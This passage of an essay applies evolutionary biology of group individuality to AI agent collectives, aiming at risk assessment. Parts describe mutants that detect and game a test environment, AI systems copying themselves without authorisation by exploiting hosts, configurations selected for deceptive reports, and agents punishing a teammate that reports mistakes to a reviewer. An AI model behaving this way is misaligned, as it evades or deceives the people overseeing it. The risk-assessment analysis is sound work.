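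Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a check of this kind that examines whether a system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in them, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach through channels such as browsers and cloud services. The first four items are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns the damage a lineage could do. Their example is Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during a single run. They also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records. An assessor could use these records to see whether a developer has been copying whole teams or only their parts.

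### Components that a lineage makes for itself

In the bacterial experiments, the reproductive cells began as cheats inside the mat. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) uses them to introduce the broader idea of an autogenic transition, in which a lineage itself produces a new component that becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring. Biologists usually explain a new individual instead as a union of lineages that were already separate, whether relatives or unlike partners.

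Most things that lineages produce never combine with them to form a new individual. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and tools and language have transformed human life without creating a new individual. Other products break away, as when cancer cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some marine bivalves escaped the bodies that produced them and spread from animal to animal as separate lineages. According to Rainey, the outcome depends on whether reproduction and inheritance come to operate on the producer and the product together.

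AI is also something that a lineage has produced, and Rainey considers three ways in which it might combine with humans.

AI systems that never reproduce could come to mediate much of human life. Developers would retrain and update them, as they do with current language models, and how many descendants people left might depend on how well they worked with these systems. But only the humans would have children, so no human-AI pair would produce a new pair that inherited both partners' traits, and selection would have no lineages of pairs to favour. Rainey considers an extreme version in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. He thinks this comes closer to an evolutionary transition in individuality but still falls short, because the human-AI pair does not reproduce as a whole.

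AI systems that replicate could form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with humans, much as two kinds of simple cell once joined to form the eukaryotic cell. The AI systems' interests could diverge from those of their human partners, as happens in biological symbioses.

Each child could receive an AI system copied from the ones its parents used, including what those had learned. The device could change, as long as a stable rule ensured that its contents passed from parent to child. The pair of human and AI would then have parents and offspring, and Rainey regards this as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Selection on such pairs would be very slow because each generation would last as long as a human one, whereas a developer can run many generations of a configuration in a week.

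Rainey's remarks about businesses fit current AI better. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company put its routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions into a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and form a company that resembled its parent. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most faithful descendants, without anyone having to inherit anything from their own parents. Such companies would probably select, train or keep employees according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

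Rainey adds that humans would not necessarily control such a composite just because they produced the AI. By comparison, mitochondria have lost most of their ancestors' genes and now function as part of a cell that the nucleus controls.

These scenarios are conditional, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology states that the paper does not predict any of them. Rainey and Michael Hochberg went somewhat further in an earlier article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), excerpted by Complexity Digest. They argue that humans and AI could come to function as one integrated individual as their dependence on each other grows.

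### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry, who helped found the study of major transitions, has joined the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels in warning about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract of their April 2026 paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they suggest that it could mark a shift in the units and substrates of evolution. A population of separate AI agents could bring about this shift without any group of them becoming one individual, so the paper is not evidence that AI collectives are becoming organisms.

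Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans decide what reproduces, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems reproduce and compete without human control. They consider even the breeder scenario dangerous. Farmers have bred animals for traits that leave the farmer in control, but developers select for intelligence, which may help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also reports their warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for ways to evade it.

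Rainey's magazine essay gives a small-scale example from Avida, a platform on which simple programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep out fast-replicating mutants, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated any that grew faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that detected the test environment and paused their growth there, so they passed the test and came to dominate the main population. These programs were far simpler than any current AI system and had little or no intelligence. Evolving a way around the test required only reproduction, variation and a test that the programs could detect.

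### "Designed, not evolved"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the evolutionary comparison misleads people about present AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he describes AI development as domestication, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. In *What Does AI Want?*, he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler adds that a single system may consist of dozens of models that start on demand for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. If this is right, the reproduction criterion seems too strict, because it rejects almost every AI collective, however closely the parts work together.

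Drexler's description fits the training of models better than the copying of configurations. A developer who keeps one team's configuration and discards another's is selecting whole systems, even if every agent in them runs for only a few minutes. Still, many teams do a single job and pass nothing on to later teams, and the objection holds for them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous, as he and Simon Friederich wrote in *The Selfish Machine*. The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI systems are to reproducing in this way.

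Reproduction matters for whether selection will refine a collective as a unit over time, but neither side's answer determines whether the collective acts as one agent today. The construction robots behave like one agent without reproducing, and a developer could copy a popular configuration thousands of times even if its agents ignored one another.

Whether the collective reproduces also affects what it may come to aim at. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on the deception. That argument is weaker for a configuration that the developer copies only when its reports look good, since deceptive reports could then help it spread. A one-off team can deceive people too, if its training or instructions lead it to, but its success will not produce more teams like it. An assessor can examine such a team once,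 before it runs, but a configuration with descendants needs reassessment as the lineage changes, because the version that passed may differ from the one now running.

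## Suppressing conflict among the parts

A collective that reproduces as a whole can still fail if some of its parts cheat, as the bacterial mats failed when cells that made no glue outgrew the ones that did. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), cooperation can withstand such cheating only if it produces a benefit and something directs enough of that benefit back to the cooperators or their relatives.

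West and colleagues say that conflict occurs when individuals disagree about the best strategy. One way to suppress it is to give the parts the same interests, so that none would gain by cheating. Another is enforcement, which leaves their interests different but removes the benefit of acting on them. Animal bodies rely mainly on shared interests, while honeybee colonies rely heavily on enforcement.

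### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others can spread even though the helper pays for it. It spreads when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper's own fitness, B is the benefit to the fitness of the one it helps, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 between members of a clone, one half between full siblings in most animals, and zero between random members of the population. A gene for helping a full sibling can therefore spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

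Family ties matter here only because relatives tend to carry the same genes. *The purpose of adaptation* defines relatedness more generally, as the statistical association between the heritable traits of social partners. With this definition, we can calculate relatedness for AI agents that have no family tree, such as the sharers in the earlier example. Eight of the ten sharers belonged to a group that was 80% sharers and two to a group that was 20% sharers, so the average sharer's group was 68% sharers (counting the agent itself). The average non-sharer's group was 32% sharers, so relatedness is the difference, 0.36.

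Each sharer lost 0.5 copies by sharing, and each member of a group made up entirely of sharers received 2 extra copies. Relatedness was 0.36, and since 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5, Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread, as it did. If the groups had held seven and three sharers, relatedness would have been 0.16, and sharing would have declined. The rule gives the same answer as the Price equation because both describe the same process.

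High relatedness removes conflict only in special cases. A helper has no reason to disagree with the rest of its group if the offspring it could help raise are as closely related to it as its own would be. In a clone, its relatedness to both is 1. In most sexual species, its relatedness to both is one half if its parents mate only with each other for life, because the helper is then raising full siblings.

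West and colleagues find that the transitions between relatives have happened only under these conditions. Organisms that can live only as multicellular bodies have evolved only where daughter cells stay together after dividing. In some slime moulds, separate cells instead gather to form a body. The cells in such a body can be very closely related, but they still compete and can still live alone. Insect colonies with permanent helpers have likewise evolved only where mothers mated with a single male for life or reproduced asexually. Queens that mate with many males, such as honeybee queens, evolved later.

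### Passing through a single cell

An animal begins as one cell, so its cells start out genetically identical. Mutation creates some differences as they divide, and a mutant cell may multiply at the body's expense. But the next generation starts from one cell again, so a mutant line cannot keep living alongside the normal cells it exploits.

Suppose a tenth of the cells in a parent group are cheats. If each new group is founded by ten cells picked at random, only 35% of new groups will be free of cheats, and nearly all the rest will be mixed. Nine-tenths of the variation then lies within groups, where cheats have the advantage. With this bottleneck, one cell founds each group, so 90% of new groups contain no cheats and 10% contain only cheats. All the variation then lies between groups, and the cheats have no cooperators to exploit.

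AI agents that run on the same model can also come to differ, because each builds up its own notes and memories. If a developer restarts a team with every agent's memory intact, those differences remain, and some may benefit an agent at its teammates' expense. Starting all the new team's agents from one saved state would act as a bottleneck.

### Fair division of chromosomes

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and put one into each egg or sperm. When this division (meiosis) is fair, each copy gets into half of the eggs or sperm. A gene then cannot gain on its counterpart within the body and can only do better by helping the whole organism leave more offspring.

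Some genes, like those on the fruit fly's X chromosome, break the rule. In the earlier example of gene variants A and B, fair division would have given each variant an average of one and a half of the three reproductive cells and ended the contest within the organism.

The division only has to be fair in expectation. If a lottery decides which member of a group reproduces, and nobody can influence the draw, the members cannot compete to reproduce. A developer could do the same by choosing at random which member of a successful team to copy. Choosing the member with the best individual record would bring the competition back.

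### Worker policing

In bees, ants and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a worker that has never mated can still lay eggs that develop into sons. She has a genetic reason to do so because she is more closely related to a son (0.5) than to a brother (0.25). In honeybee colonies, other workers destroy most of these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing.

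To measure what policing achieves, Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, first calculate how many workers would lay eggs without it. If e workers already lay and w do not, a worker who switches to laying replaces about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons. As she also stops working, the colony's output falls by about 1/w. Ratnieks and Wenseleers value relatives on a scale that also takes account of how much each sex contributes to later generations. In a large colony without policing, a worker's sons have a value of 1 on this scale, while her sisters and the other males she helps to rear each have a value of r, the relatedness between workers. Laying stops being worthwhile when

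(1 − r)/e = 2r/w

so the proportion of workers that lay settles at (1 − r)/(1 + r). If the queen has mated once, r is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which brings r down to 0.3 and raises the prediction to 54%.

In honeybee colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers reproduce. When the colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay eggs, which is at least a 400-fold increase and fairly close to the prediction. The end of policing may not explain all of the increase, because a colony without a queen will die out anyway, so a worker has less to lose if she stops working.

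Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) studied nine species of wasp and the honeybee, dissecting workers to find out which were reproducing. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing destroyed a larger share of those eggs. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid in species where they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid where they were more closely related, apparently because differences in policing outweighed differences in relatedness. The same two biologists also compared 90 species, as described in *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), and found that colonies rear workers' sons 100 times less often where queens mate with several males. Policing occurred in all the species whose queens mate with several males, but in only 20% of those whose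 queens mate once.

Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens, by limiting what the larvae eat. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56% of females should develop into queens if larvae could choose, but only about 0.01% do. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical closed cells, so workers cannot ration a larva's food. Up to 20% of females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus.

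Workers in an insect colony can favor their own closer relatives by policing, or destroying eggs laid by other workers, even if this doesn't benefit the colony. When the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's average relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only 0.15 to other workers' sons. Workers are more closely related to the queen's sons whenever she has mated with more than two males. Policing can also be favored because it keeps other workers working, which may explain why it occurs in some species whose queens mate once.

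Enforcement also gives the parts a reason to evade it. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because they smell like the queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped. Bumblebee queens destroy their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

Biologists disagree about how much enforcement contributed to the major transitions. West and colleagues give it a limited role outside bees, ants and wasps, because clonal or monogamous groups had little competition to repress. They add that complete repression is hard to evolve, since each further increase tends to bring a smaller gain. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* agrees that conflict was absent when multicellular life began, but finds that it mattered later, and in insect colonies from the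 start. Brandvain and Wade's (2007) models in *The evolution of competition and policing* complicate the idea that policing needs close relatives. When competition and policing influence each other, less related groups can favour more burdensome policing, because they have more competition to suppress.

A developer can build repression of competition into a system instead of waiting for it to evolve. For example, giving every agent a fixed computing budget that its teammates cannot take from removes competition for computing resources. Agents may still compete in other ways, such as for easy tasks.

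### Three criteria

Biologists also disagree about how little conflict a group must have before it counts as a single organism. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) gives the strictest of three well-known answers. It distinguishes group selection, in which differences between groups change how common a gene is, from group adaptation, in which selection shapes a group's traits as if the group were trying to maximise its own reproductive success. The sharing example involves group selection without group adaptation, because non-sharers were gaining within both groups.

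Gardner and Grafen examine when the second description is justified by treating each group as an agent that chooses among possible traits, then checking six links between this picture and the mathematics of selection. For example, if every group has the best possible traits, no gene should change in frequency and no rare variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall equally short of the best, at least one rare variant should be able to spread.

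All six links hold for clonal groups, which are mathematically equivalent to individual organisms in this respect. Four of the links hold when members differ genetically but competition among them is completely repressed, so that all have the same expected success. None holds in general when members differ and can compete.

The links that fail under repression concern groups that could do better but remain as they are. Suppose a team of AI agents would do better if all its members switched to a new message format, but a single agent gains nothing by switching alone. If teams are made of copies, an agent with the new format has teammates that use it too, so the format can spread. In mixed teams, a rare agent with the new format nearly always has teammates that use the old one, so the teams may keep the worse format indefinitely, even though no member competes with another.

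Gardner and Grafen accept that no real group is wholly free of internal selection, and they count a group as a superorganism if the effect of that selection is negligible. They reject sterile workers as a test because a clone can qualify even if all its members reproduce, and because sterile workers can still be in conflict over matters such as the ratio of males to females. They also argue that policing causes group adaptation but cannot itself be a group adaptation, because a group functions as a unit only once policing is in place. Their model leaves out groups whose members belong to different classes from the start, which matters for AI teams with fixed roles. Twyman and Gardner (2026) point out that "superorganism" originally meant an insect colony with castes, which is one of the groups left out.

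David Queller and Joan Strassmann's criterion needs no model of selection. *Beyond society* (2009) defines an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, and does not require them to be clonal, in physical contact or of the same species. It places groups on two axes, cooperation and conflict. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release, Strassmann explained why they use two axes: "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict. It's absence of cooperation."

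The two axes, cooperation and conflict, produce four kinds of group. Organisms, such as honeybee colonies, have high cooperation and low conflict. Societies, such as human cities, have high levels of both. Competitors, such as lions and gazelles, have conflict but little cooperation, and simple groups have little of either. In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann class an ordinary clone of aphids as a simple group because the insects, being genetically identical, have little to fight about but also do little for one another. A thousand copies of a model that work on separate tasks and never communicate are also a simple group.

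Queller and Strassmann judge a group by how much its members actually cooperate and conflict. They treat genetic similarity as a possible explanation for this behavior, not a substitute for observing it. Their approach suits AI collectives because the parts have no genes and a developer can record their messages and actions.

West and colleagues describe a transition in two steps: a cooperative group forms, then becomes an integrated unit as its members specialise, communicate and come to depend on each other. The transition is complete when members can no longer reproduce outside the group and conflict is so slight that the group acts as a single maximising agent. *Melipona* colonies meet only the first of these conditions, because they produce surplus queens.

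The three criteria agree on honeybees and on human societies but give different answers for some other groups:

| | Gardner and Grafen | Queller and Strassmann | West and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Nearly, because policing represses almost all competition | Organism | Yes |
| Clone of social aphids, with soldiers | Yes, as a clonal group | Organism | No, because it can breed without its soldiers |
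| Squid and its luminous bacteria | Not covered by the model | Organism | No, because the squid can live without them |
| Human societies | No | Society | No |

The two axes are the most useful starting point for risk assessment, because an assessor can apply them to a collective that has dissimilar parts and no ancestry. Gardner and Grafen's criterion becomes more useful when a developer copies teams over many rounds and the assessor wants to know what those teams will come to maximise.

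A collective can count as a single agent in some activities and not in others. West and colleagues note that a colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* can count as a single agent when it forages or disposes of refuse, even though its queen and workers clearly conflict over how many males and females to raise. *Contextual organismality* objects that sorting groups into categories treats them as static, and favors studying the conditions under which a group stays together or breaks up. A team of AI agents might likewise cooperate fully when computing time is plentiful and compete when it is scarce, so an assessor should test the team in both conditions.

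### A sacrifice for 600 others

West and colleagues warn that satisfying Hamilton's rule does not complete a transition, and that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for lower relatedness. Suppose, for example, that 601 AI agents each have a task to pass. One agent can spend time writing notes for the rest, which lowers its own chance of passing by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of each of the other 600 by one percentage point.

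Writing the notes loses the agent 0.05 of a pass and gains other agents 600 × 0.01 = 6 passes. If we replace relatedness with the value the agent places on another agent's success relative to its own, writing the notes is worthwhile when that value times 6 exceeds 0.05, which means the value must exceed 0.0083, or about 0.8%. An agent that cares a hundred times as much about its own task as about another agent's could still make the sacrifice.

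Suppose the agent values each other agent's success at 1% of its own. It will then write the notes, but it will also take computing time from a teammate, even if this turns the teammate's certain pass into a certain failure, to raise its own chance of passing by two percentage points. It values the teammate's loss at 0.01 and its own gain at 0.02. It would never give up a 5% chance of passing to help only one other agent, even if its help turned certain failure into certain success. Sacrifices that benefit hundreds of others, such as those by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, are therefore weak evidence that a collective has a single purpose. Sacrifices in which an agent loses about as much as one teammate gains would be much better evidence.

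### Same parameters, same goals?

A biological clone, whose members have a relatedness of 1, easily meets Gardner and Grafen's criterion. A thousand copies of one model resemble such a clone, but the analogy fails when training rewards each copy only for its own run, because a copy then gets no reward for helping an exact duplicate.

Identical copies of a model can have opposed interests. Suppose training has given a model the goal of making its own run pass, and two copies share a computing budget that is enough for only one of them. The copies are in conflict because their identical parameters give each one the goal of making its own run pass. The conflict would disappear if the goal were for the project to succeed, whichever copy completed it. Two different models with that goal would have more of a common purpose than two identical copies that each aim to make their own run pass.

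A developer can nevertheless make copies of a model resemble a clone, either by rewarding them as a team or by selecting models according to how well their copies work together. If the developer tests each candidate model in teams made up only of its own copies, and keeps the model whose teams score best, copies that help each other make their model more likely to be kept. If the developer tests each candidate alone or among other models, helping its own copies improves its chances little or not at all.

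Copies may also cooperate without valuing one another's success, because they tend to behave alike. Ratnieks and Wenseleers define relatedness as a correlation in "genotype or behaviour", which can come from culture. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does has a selfish reason to cooperate, because it expects them to cheat if it cheats. This reasoning fails if the copies have different instructions or roles, or if a copy does not know that its partners are copies.

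### Experiments with language models

Researchers have language models play public goods games to test whether they cooperate. In a simple version, four players receive ten tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 16 tokens, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. If one player keeps everything and the other three give everything, that player ends up with 22 tokens and the others with 12 each.

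In experiments with people, contributions in public goods games tend to start fairly high and decline as the game is repeated, according to the review of earlier work in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Researchers have tried to sustain contributions by letting players pay to punish others, which resembles policing, or by allowing rewards. From its own experiments with language models, *Corrupted by Reasoning* concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in these games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) takes up a related question from psychology, whether deliberation makes people more selfish. Its tests include one-off public goods games in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 starts with endowments of different sizes. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so its behaviour is a poor guide to current models.

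A model that free-rides in such a game may still make large sacrifices elsewhere. In the four-player version, a player that gives one token loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total, so giving is worthwhile only for a player that values others' tokens at more than half its own. In the case of the 600 agents, the threshold was about 0.8%, so a model that values others' success at 10% of its own would write the notes but give nothing in the game.

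*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) addresses the question about copies more directly, because it studies self-recognition among language models in a repeated public goods game. A copy needs some idea of who its partners are before it can favour its own kind or count on them to choose as it does. An experimenter could separate these two motives by letting a copy choose after it has seen its partners' moves. The copy could then no longer use its own choice to infer theirs, so if it still treated copies better than other models, it would probably be favouring its own kind.

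Enforcement among AI agents could also work against the people who oversee them. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs, which would have benefited the workers that laid them. In the team whose members hide mistakes from a human reviewer, a member that reports a mistake lowers the team's score, and its teammates might stop sharing information with it or overwrite its reports. An assessor could test for this by adding an agent instructed to report every mistake it finds, and recording how the others treat it.

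## Specialisation and mutual dependence

A group can be free of conflict because its members don't interact, like a thousand copies of a model working on separate tasks. For a group to become a single agent, its members must also depend on each other. Division of labour can create this dependence but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the coders and testers in a software company divide the labour, but most of them could find work elsewhere.

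### When specialising pays

Some freshwater green algae live as balls of cells that swim by beating hair-like flagella. A cell cannot keep its flagella beating through many rounds of division, so a large ball whose cells all divided at once would sink. In the alga *Volvox*, a couple of thousand small cells swim and never reproduce, while a few large ones divide to form new balls. Biologists call the small cells the soma, or body, and the large ones, which can pass their genes to the next generation, the germ line.

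Whether specialisation benefits a group depends on how much its members lose by splitting their effort between jobs. Suppose a group has two cells and needs both survival and reproduction, so that its fitness is the cells' average survival score times their average reproduction score. A cell that does only one job scores 1 on that job and 0 on the other. Two specialists, one for each job, therefore average 0.5 on both scores and give the group a fitness of 0.25. If a cell that splits its effort equally scores only 0.4 on each job, because switching between them wastes effort, two such generalists give the group a fitness of only 0.16. But if half the effort achieves 0.7 of the result, two generalists give the group 0.49, which is higher than the specialists' 0.25.

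A solitary cell has to survive and reproduce by itself, so its fitness is the product of its two scores, which is 0.16 for a generalist and zero for either specialist. The group of specialists is fitter than the group of generalists, although neither of its cells could leave descendants on its own.

### Michod's transfer of fitness

The biologist Richard Michod has long described this change as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod 2022) measures it with counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it left the group. Michod and Deborah Shelton assume that only selection on groups can lower counterfactual fitness, because selection on individual cells would keep them fit for life alone. As a transition proceeds, counterfactual fitness can fall to zero while the group does very well.

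Counterfactual fitness also helps to identify cross-level by-products. A herd of fast deer may escape predators more often than a herd of slow ones, but a fast deer would be just as fast outside the herd. Its counterfactual fitness has not fallen, so the herd's success is not evidence of selection on herds.

A germ line can also spread because it limits cheating. In a model by Michod and Denis Roze, each group grows from a single cell, and cooperative cells sometimes mutate into defectors that multiply 10% faster. The mutation rate is 0.003 per division, and the body grows for 40 units of time. A second gene sets aside a germ line that divides for only 5 units. If one unit is one division, a line of cells has an 11% chance of mutating over the full period but only a 1.5% chance over the short one, so the germ line passes on far fewer defectors. In one run of about 60 generations, the germ-line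 gene took over, cooperative cells rose from almost none to more than 90%, and the heritability of group fitness rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

In a thesis for the University of Southampton, Ryan objects to describing any of this as a sacrifice, because he thinks the account conflates fitness with differences in fitness. A skin cell leaves no lasting line of descendants, but the egg or sperm carries the same genes, so the skin cell's evolutionary interests are the same as the body's. Ryan argues that a transition removes variation in fitness among the cells. He seems right about the cells' interests, but counterfactual fitness still works as a measure of dependence, since a skin cell could not live alone.

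Some biologists treat this loss of independent reproduction as the decisive test. Bernadou, Kramer and Korb count an insect society as having completed a major transition only if its workers are sterile (in Nonacs, Helanterä and Kapheim, eds, 2023, *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how*). Sterile workers can gain only through the colony. Because they find the food and take the risks, the queen can both lay more eggs and live longer, avoiding the usual trade-off between the two. Gardner and Grafen, by contrast, reject sterility as a test.

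Specialisation can also be one-sided. In the alga *Pleodorina starrii*, some small cells only swim, while the rest both swim and reproduce. Michod notes that in this family of algae, specialised body cells evolved before specialised reproductive ones. When one part of a collective is a narrow specialist, the other parts may still be generalists that could manage without it.

### Three scales for collectives

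The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith prefers gradations to a single test. In Godfrey-Smith (2009), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he places collectives on three scales:

- Bottleneck: how far each new collective passes through a narrow stage, ideally one cell.
- Germ line: how far reproduction is restricted to certain parts.
- Integration: how far the parts divide the labour and depend on one another, and how clearly the collective is distinct from its parent and offspring.

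A collective that scores high on all three is a clear case of something that reproduces in its own right. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in a symposium on the book, point to the diagram in which humans sit close to oaks and *Volvox* and a long way from aspen groves and buffalo herds. (An aspen grove spreads by sending up new trunks from its roots, without a single-cell stage.)

Here is how a sponge, a honeybee colony and a buffalo herd compare:

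| | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | High when it grows from an egg, low when it grows from a bud or a broken piece | Low, because feeding cells can turn into sperm | Medium, with specialised cells but no nerves or muscles |
| Honeybee colony | Fairly high, because one queen lays nearly all the eggs | High, because workers rarely reproduce | High |
| Buffalo herd | Low, because many animals leave together when a herd splits | Low, because most adults can breed | Low, because the animals do much the same things |

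Ryan rates honeybees similarly high, and gives a low rating to a communal sweat bee, *Agapostemon virescens*, whose females share a nest but can all reproduce and do not specialise. A honeybee colony still has a wider bottleneck than an individual animal, because a queen carries sperm from about ten males and leaves the old nest with a swarm of workers. But those workers soon die, and her offspring replace them.

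Godfrey-Smith uses the example of a buffalo herd to show how unclear the idea of reproduction can be. When a herd grows and splits in two, it is doubtful that the herd has reproduced, because the births of individual buffalo already explain everything that happened. A similar doubt arises when a company doubles the number of AI agents on a project and then divides them into two teams.

Intermediate cases are common. Some sea anemones form mats in which certain members reproduce and others fight neighbouring colonies. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, calls the integration of these colonies very partial, because each anemone interacts only with those near it. A large team of AI agents that each exchange messages with only a few others may resemble such a mat.

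An organism can also score high on one scale and low on another. Planarian flatworms often reproduce by splitting in two, so they have no bottleneck, and their cells accumulate genetic differences over many generations, but they still develop and behave like other animals. Ryan adds that a bottleneck and a germ line help make selection act on the whole, while integration is largely a result of such selection. A designer can integrate an AI team from the start, so a team's high score for integration is weak evidence about its scores on the other two scales.

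### Snowflake yeast

Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), William Ratcliff and colleagues tested whether selection for size could make it become multicellular. They grew ten populations in shaken tubes, let each tube stand for 45 minutes once a day, and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to survive. Within 60 days, branching clusters that the researchers named snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

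The clusters form because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. As a cluster grows, crowding strains the joints between cells until a branch breaks off and starts a new cluster. The cells of a branch all descend from the cell at its base, so the clusters have a genetic bottleneck without having evolved one for the purpose. In some strains, more cells also began to die early. The researchers interpreted this as a simple division of labour, because dead cells create weak points where branches can break off, which lets the cluster produce more offspring.

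*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), by G. Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues, describes a longer experiment, with 600 daily rounds of selection over about 3,000 yeast generations. In populations that could not use oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times larger, large enough to see without a microscope, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells grew longer and their branches became entangled, so a cluster held together even after many joints had broken. Clusters in populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic.

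These experiments show that the first steps towards a multicellular body can happen quickly, and that selection can then improve traits that only a group has, such as the toughness of a cluster. They don't show a completed transition. Almost any living cell in a snowflake can still found a new cluster, so there is no germ line. The cells stay attached because a gene is broken, and repairing it lets them live alone again. The researchers also supplied the daily test that favoured larger clusters. Some biologists add that yeast has multicellular relatives and may have inherited part of what it needed.

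On Godfrey-Smith's scales, a snowflake yeast cluster would score high on bottleneck and low on germ line. Its integration is mostly mechanical. Growth in size alone is therefore poor evidence that a collective has become one individual.

### How the parts' interactions are organised

In *Design for an Individual*, Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) propose that a collective becomes a new individual because of how the interactions between its parts are organised. They draw on a distinction from machine learning.

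Two agents each see one bit, a 0 or a 1 chosen at random, and must jointly output whether the bits differ. Computer scientists call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". An agent that works alone can do no better than guess, because the other bit is equally likely to match its own or not. If one agent passes its bit to the other, the pair is always right. Compare a task in which they must report both bits and get half a point for each:

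| | Nobody sees a bit | One agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report both bits | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Report whether the bits differ | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the reporting task, each agent adds 25 points whether or not the other is present, so we can score each agent separately and add the scores. In the XOR task, an agent adds nothing when it works alone and 50 points when the other is present, so we can't explain the result by giving each agent a separate score.

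Watson and colleagues also require that the effect of one part reverse depending on the state of the other. Suppose the agents instead had to output whether both bits are 1. A lone agent scores 75%, which it could also get by always answering no, and the pair scores 100%. The agents help each other, but a 1 from either of them never counts towards a no. In the XOR task, a 1 from the first agent makes the answer yes if the second agent's bit is 0 and no if that bit is 1.

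The same reversal occurs when cells divide the labour. In a pair that needs one reproductive cell and one body cell, each cell does best in the job its partner isn't doing, so selection favours the ability to differ from one's partner rather than either job. Bourrat's test is easier to pass than Watson and colleagues'. The ten AI agents that completed more tasks together than apart would meet its first condition even if a faster agent sped up every team it joined. Watson and colleagues would not count that case, because selection on individual agents would favour speed anyway, and being in a team would change only how strongly it did so.

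A group is harder to reproduce when its parts differ. If it regrows from one cell, its cells start out alike, but if different kinds of cells found it together, the faster-growing kind may take over. Watson and colleagues describe two solutions. Cells with the same genes can take on different jobs as they develop, as in animals, or different parts can reproduce in step, as chromosomes do. AI developers have used both solutions without evolution, by giving copies of one model different instructions or by copying a configuration that contains several different models.

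Watson and colleagues' larger hypothesis is that a new individual needs intermediate steps between the states of its parts and the behaviour of the whole, and that selection among the parts might build these steps. A neural network needs similar steps to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two input bits is on. A single layer of simple artificial neurons cannot compute XOR, because each input can push the output in only one direction. The network needs an intermediate layer, with one unit that responds to "first bit only" and another that responds to "second bit only", and an output unit that responds to either.

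This remains a hypothesis. In one of the earlier models they describe, the interactions in a simulated community of species encoded the rules of a Sudoku puzzle. Natural selection acting on each species separately changed those interactions so that, in many cases, the community settled into correct solutions. But the species still reproduced on their own, and the community did not reproduce as a whole. They acknowledge that none of their models had yet produced a transition. The XOR condition also can't be enough to make something an agent, since a few transistors in a pocket calculator meet it.

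### Teams of AI agents

In many AI teams, one agent coordinates several subordin
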